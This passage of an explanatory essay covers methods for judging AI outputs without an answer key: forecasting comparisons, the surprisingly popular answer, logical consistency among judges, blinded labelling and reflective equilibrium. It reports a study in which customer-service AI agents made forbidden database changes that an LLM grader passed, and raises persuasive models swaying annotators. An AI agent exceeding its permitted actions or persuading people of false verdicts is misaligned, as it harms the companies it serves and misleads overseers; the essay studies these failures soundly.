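Although the teams tied, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Using more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

The tie is evidence about what experience contributes to forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes that he still thinks language models lack the tacit knowledge of how things tend to go that people get from living. But he considers such judgment less important than he used to, because people often rely on it when a full analysis would take too long, and an AI agent can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, the company's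 agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If he is right, the bots may have matched human accuracy without acquiring human judgment.

Checking forecasts against outcomes can expose an error that every forecaster shares, which comparing forecasters with each other would miss. The Metaculus score for the two teams measures only the difference between them. If both gave an event a 10% chance and it happened, they would tie on that question. A developer therefore has to look at each team's accuracy as well as which team won. But outcomes take time to arrive, and acting on a forecast can change them.

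### The surprisingly popular answer

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) showed how a crowd can reveal the right answer even when the majority is wrong. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they expected others to answer. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 say yes and 35 say no. Those who say yes expect 90% of people to agree with them. Those who say no know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that many people will get the question wrong, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is that 83% will say yes (0.65 × 90 + 0.35 × 70) and 17% will say no. The method chooses "no" because it is more popular than people predicted, at 35% against 17%. In tests that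 included general knowledge and dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, Prelec and his colleagues found that the method made about 21% fewer errors than majority vote.

The idea grew out of Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), which pays people for honest answers that nobody can verify. One part of each person's score depends on the answer:

Answer score = ln(actual share who gave this answer / predicted share)

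Prelec averages the predictions geometrically, which gives 82% for yes and 15% for no. Each "no" therefore earns 0.87 and each "yes" loses 0.24. The other part of the score rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers.

This method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who was hurt by a joke will usually expect hurt to be more common than people who weren't hurt expect it to be. So to her, "it hurt" is the answer most likely to be more popular than the crowd predicts. Prelec proved that if everyone else answers honestly, she can't expect to gain by lying. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and reason correctly from their own opinions.

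A developer could use the truth serum for questions about felt states, where users may have reasons to distort their answers. The method gives users a reason to be honest, but it can't correct an honest mistake. On a question of value, a surprisingly popular answer may mean very little. If annotators predict that 17% of them will call a joke cruel and 35% do, they have underestimated how many of them object, but this doesn't show that the joke is cruel.

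On factual questions, the method relies on informed people knowing what uninformed people think. If the 35 people who know about Harrisburg assume that nearly everyone else does, they might predict that only 20% will say yes. If the others predict 70%, the average prediction is 52.5%. The actual share is 65%, so "yes" is the surprisingly popular answer and the method chooses wrongly. The method also fails if the minority shares a false belief. Suppose 35 of 100 annotators wrongly believe that a safe medicine is dangerous, and they know that most people disagree. Their answers and predictions could be identical to those in the Pennsylvania example, and the method would select the false answer. And if all the radiologists miss a fracture and expect their colleagues to miss it, the method can't detect the error because no answer is more popular than predicted.

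### What disagreement proves

A developer can draw some conclusions from judges' answers by logic alone, even without asking for predictions. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the observation that when judges disagree on a factual question, at least one must be wrong, while complete agreement doesn't rule out any possibility about how accurate they are.

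When two raters choose between two possible labels, exactly one of them is wrong each time they disagree. Suppose they label 100 chatbot replies safe or unsafe and disagree on 16. They have made at least 16 mistakes between them, so at least one of them has made 8 or more and can be no more than 92% accurate. If the developer requires 95% accuracy, at least one rater falls short. The developer can't tell from the disagreements which rater that is, or whether the raters were right about the 84 replies on which they agreed.

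Corrada-Emmanuel also works out what can be inferred from only the number of times a judge used each label. In a test of ten items, each either "a" or "b", there are 286 possible combinations of how many items are really "a" and how many of each kind the judge got right. If the judge labeled four items "a" and six "b", only 35 combinations remain, because zero to four of the "a" labels and zero to six of the "b" labels can be correct (5 × 7 = 35).

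Corrada-Emmanuel applies this to a human panel and GPT-4, which each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the first answer, the second or a tie. The panel chose the first answer 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. He reports that no answer key would let both judges score above about 46% on every kind of verdict. But the totals alone rule out less than he suggests, because if the correct verdict was the first answer 6 times, the second 14 times and a tie 5 times, both judges could have got at least 60% of every kind right.

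When judges agree, checking their judgments for contradictions can't show whether they are right. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a test of AI on 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, recommends supporting judgments with further evidence that doesn't depend on its evaluators' opinions, such as formal proofs and reproduced calculations.

### Controlling what the judges see

Judges may agree because they influenced one another or read the same AI's opinion first. A researcher can prevent this by having them work separately and hiding other verdicts from them, including the AI's, which is called blinding.

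Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used blinded human labels to find out which automatic graders of AI agents to trust. The agents handled customer requests for an airline and a shop, and could change the company's database. Two people separately labelled 120 of these conversations for whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed company policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They saw the policy, the conversation and the changes the agent made, but not the model's identity, the benchmark's answer key or any automatic grader's verdict.

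The annotators disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 conversations. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.69 for handling the request and 0.48 for the decision about the database. For policy, they met to agree on a criterion and then separately relabelled every conversation, but kappa was still only 0.31. They settled the 62 conversations in a meeting, wrote down a reason for each decision and kept their original labels, so readers can trace how the final labels were reached.

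Comparison with the labels revealed a serious weakness in a common kind of grader, a language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the agent succeeded. It gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, yet it passed all 11 conversations in which the annotators found that the agent had made a forbidden change. A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether the agent had changed the database when the task called for no change. This is weak evidence that the rule works well, because the 11 were by definition cases with an unexpected change. The rule caught only 24 of the 53 conversations in which the annotators found that the agent had made the wrong decision about the database.

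Blinding kept the graders' verdicts from influencing the labels, but the two annotators were still not fully independent. One was Im, who designed the study, and the other was a product manager at the same organisation. If people there share a mistaken reading of the policy, both annotators would have applied it.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured what can happen when people are not blinded to an AI's suggestions. The 410 participants labelled quotations from community conversations. The main set was about COVID-19 in New York and had 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by an AI and could accept or reject them.

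The overlap between GPT-4's labels and the majority's was 40% when annotators worked without suggestions and 81–87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the same model scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text.

The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about New Yorkers. Unaided annotators found four quotations in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data, while annotators who saw the suggestions found 19. The annotators who saw the suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident.

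Some of the added labels may have been right, because a suggestion can point out something a tired reader missed. The experiment had no independent answer key, so it can't show how many were. It does show that the higher score can't be taken as evidence of GPT-4's accuracy. The annotators were crowdworkers, and experts might resist suggestions better. A developer could record each person's label before showing the suggestion, then ask for a reason if they change it.

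### Coherence as a check on values

Blinding can stop annotators from copying one another's judgments, but it can't show whether those judgments are right. The best-known method for testing value judgments is reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with considered judgments, which she makes when she is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she finds less convincing on reflection, and continues until her judgments and principles fit together.

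Suppose an annotator thinks a chatbot was cruel to joke about death to a bereaved user. She proposes that chatbots should never joke about death to bereaved people. Then she considers a widow who asks for a funny line for her husband's eulogy. Refusing her seems wrong, so the annotator changes the principle to allow jokes the bereaved person asks for. Next she imagines a user who has lost his father and asks for a joke mocking his grieving sister. The new principle allows it, but she still thinks it would be cruel, so she adds that the joke must not target someone else's grief. She then applies the principle to her old labels, finds two that conflict with it, and decides she gave them carelessly.

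The method can therefore correct particular judgments without an answer key. But the philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that making judgments coherent doesn't make them credible if there was no reason to trust them in the first place. For example, annotators who all hear one dialect as rude might label ordinary complaints in that dialect as abusive and adopt the principle that chatbots should end abusive conversations. Their judgments would fit the principle perfectly despite their shared bias.

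Norman Daniels, a defender of the method, replied that people should also test their judgments against rival moral theories and everything else they have reason to believe, an approach called wide reflective equilibrium. This would help with the dialect, because the annotators would have to consider evidence about what its speakers mean. The reply is weaker when a bias doesn't rest on a factual mistake. If the annotators understand the complaints but think these speakers' feelings matter less, their judgments could remain coherent however much they learned about the dialect. People with different starting points are more likely to challenge such a view, which is a reason to include the speakers themselves, but no procedure guarantees that the challenge will succeed.

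### When the AI is right and the answer key is wrong

An AI's answers can sometimes expose errors in expert judgments. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, which specialists supplied along with solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong, but when the researchers looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answers to the affected problems were all right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

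The people found the errors, using Astra's answers to decide where to look. They could do this because each problem had a definite answer and a chain of reasoning that led to it. A specialist who doubted the result could go back through the calculation until she found the faulty step. She didn't have to trust Astra, and she could recognise the mistake by the standards she had originally used. Seeing Astra's answer might have swayed her, as suggestions swayed Schroeder's annotators, but her calculation would not have confirmed a wrong answer.

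Rechecking only the answers that disagree with the key misses any mistake that the specialist and the model share. The same limitation applies to most of the benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited. The specialist and the model are less likely to share a mistake on a long calculation with a hard-to-guess answer than on a yes-or-no label, where two judges can easily reach the same wrong answer for different reasons.

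Even in physics, this kind of correction works only for some judgments. Chandra and colleagues say that AI agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems and tend to propose ones that focus on uninteresting details. They base this on their own experience and acknowledge that others may disagree. If Astra insisted that one of its problems was interesting, the physicists would have no calculation to check. They could only see whether work on the problem led to worthwhile results, or whether Astra's reasons changed their minds.

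A person's report of a felt state can be checked by asking them again. Suppose a patient rates her pain at 2 out of 10 and a model predicts 6. The prediction can't override her report, but it may reflect signs that she is understating her pain because she wants to go home. A nurse could explain the scale, tell her that her answer won't delay her discharge, and ask again. If she now says 6, her new report corrects the old one.

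The question might lead her to give a higher number, so a hospital would need to test the model more carefully. It could pick 20 patients the model flags as having understated their pain and 20 it doesn't, and have nurses ask all 40 again without knowing which group each patient is in. If 9 of the flagged patients raise their ratings and only 3 of the others do, the model has probably correctly detected understated pain in about six patients.

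On a question of value, a model could show annotators that they have relied on a false claim, judged two identical cases differently, or broken a principle they accept. Annotators can check each of these errors, much as the specialists checked their calculations. But an annotator who sees that a principle conflicts with her judgment can give up either one, whereas a physicist who finds a wrong sign in her calculation has to change the answer. If the annotator understands the model's argument and still rejects it after careful thought, there may be no other way to prove her wrong.

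A fluent argument can persuade people of something false, so an annotator's change of mind doesn't prove that the model was right. To check, a developer could have the model defend its real verdict to one group of annotators and argue just as hard for the opposite verdict to another. If both groups come to agree with the verdict they heard defended, the model's skill at persuasion is the more likely explanation.
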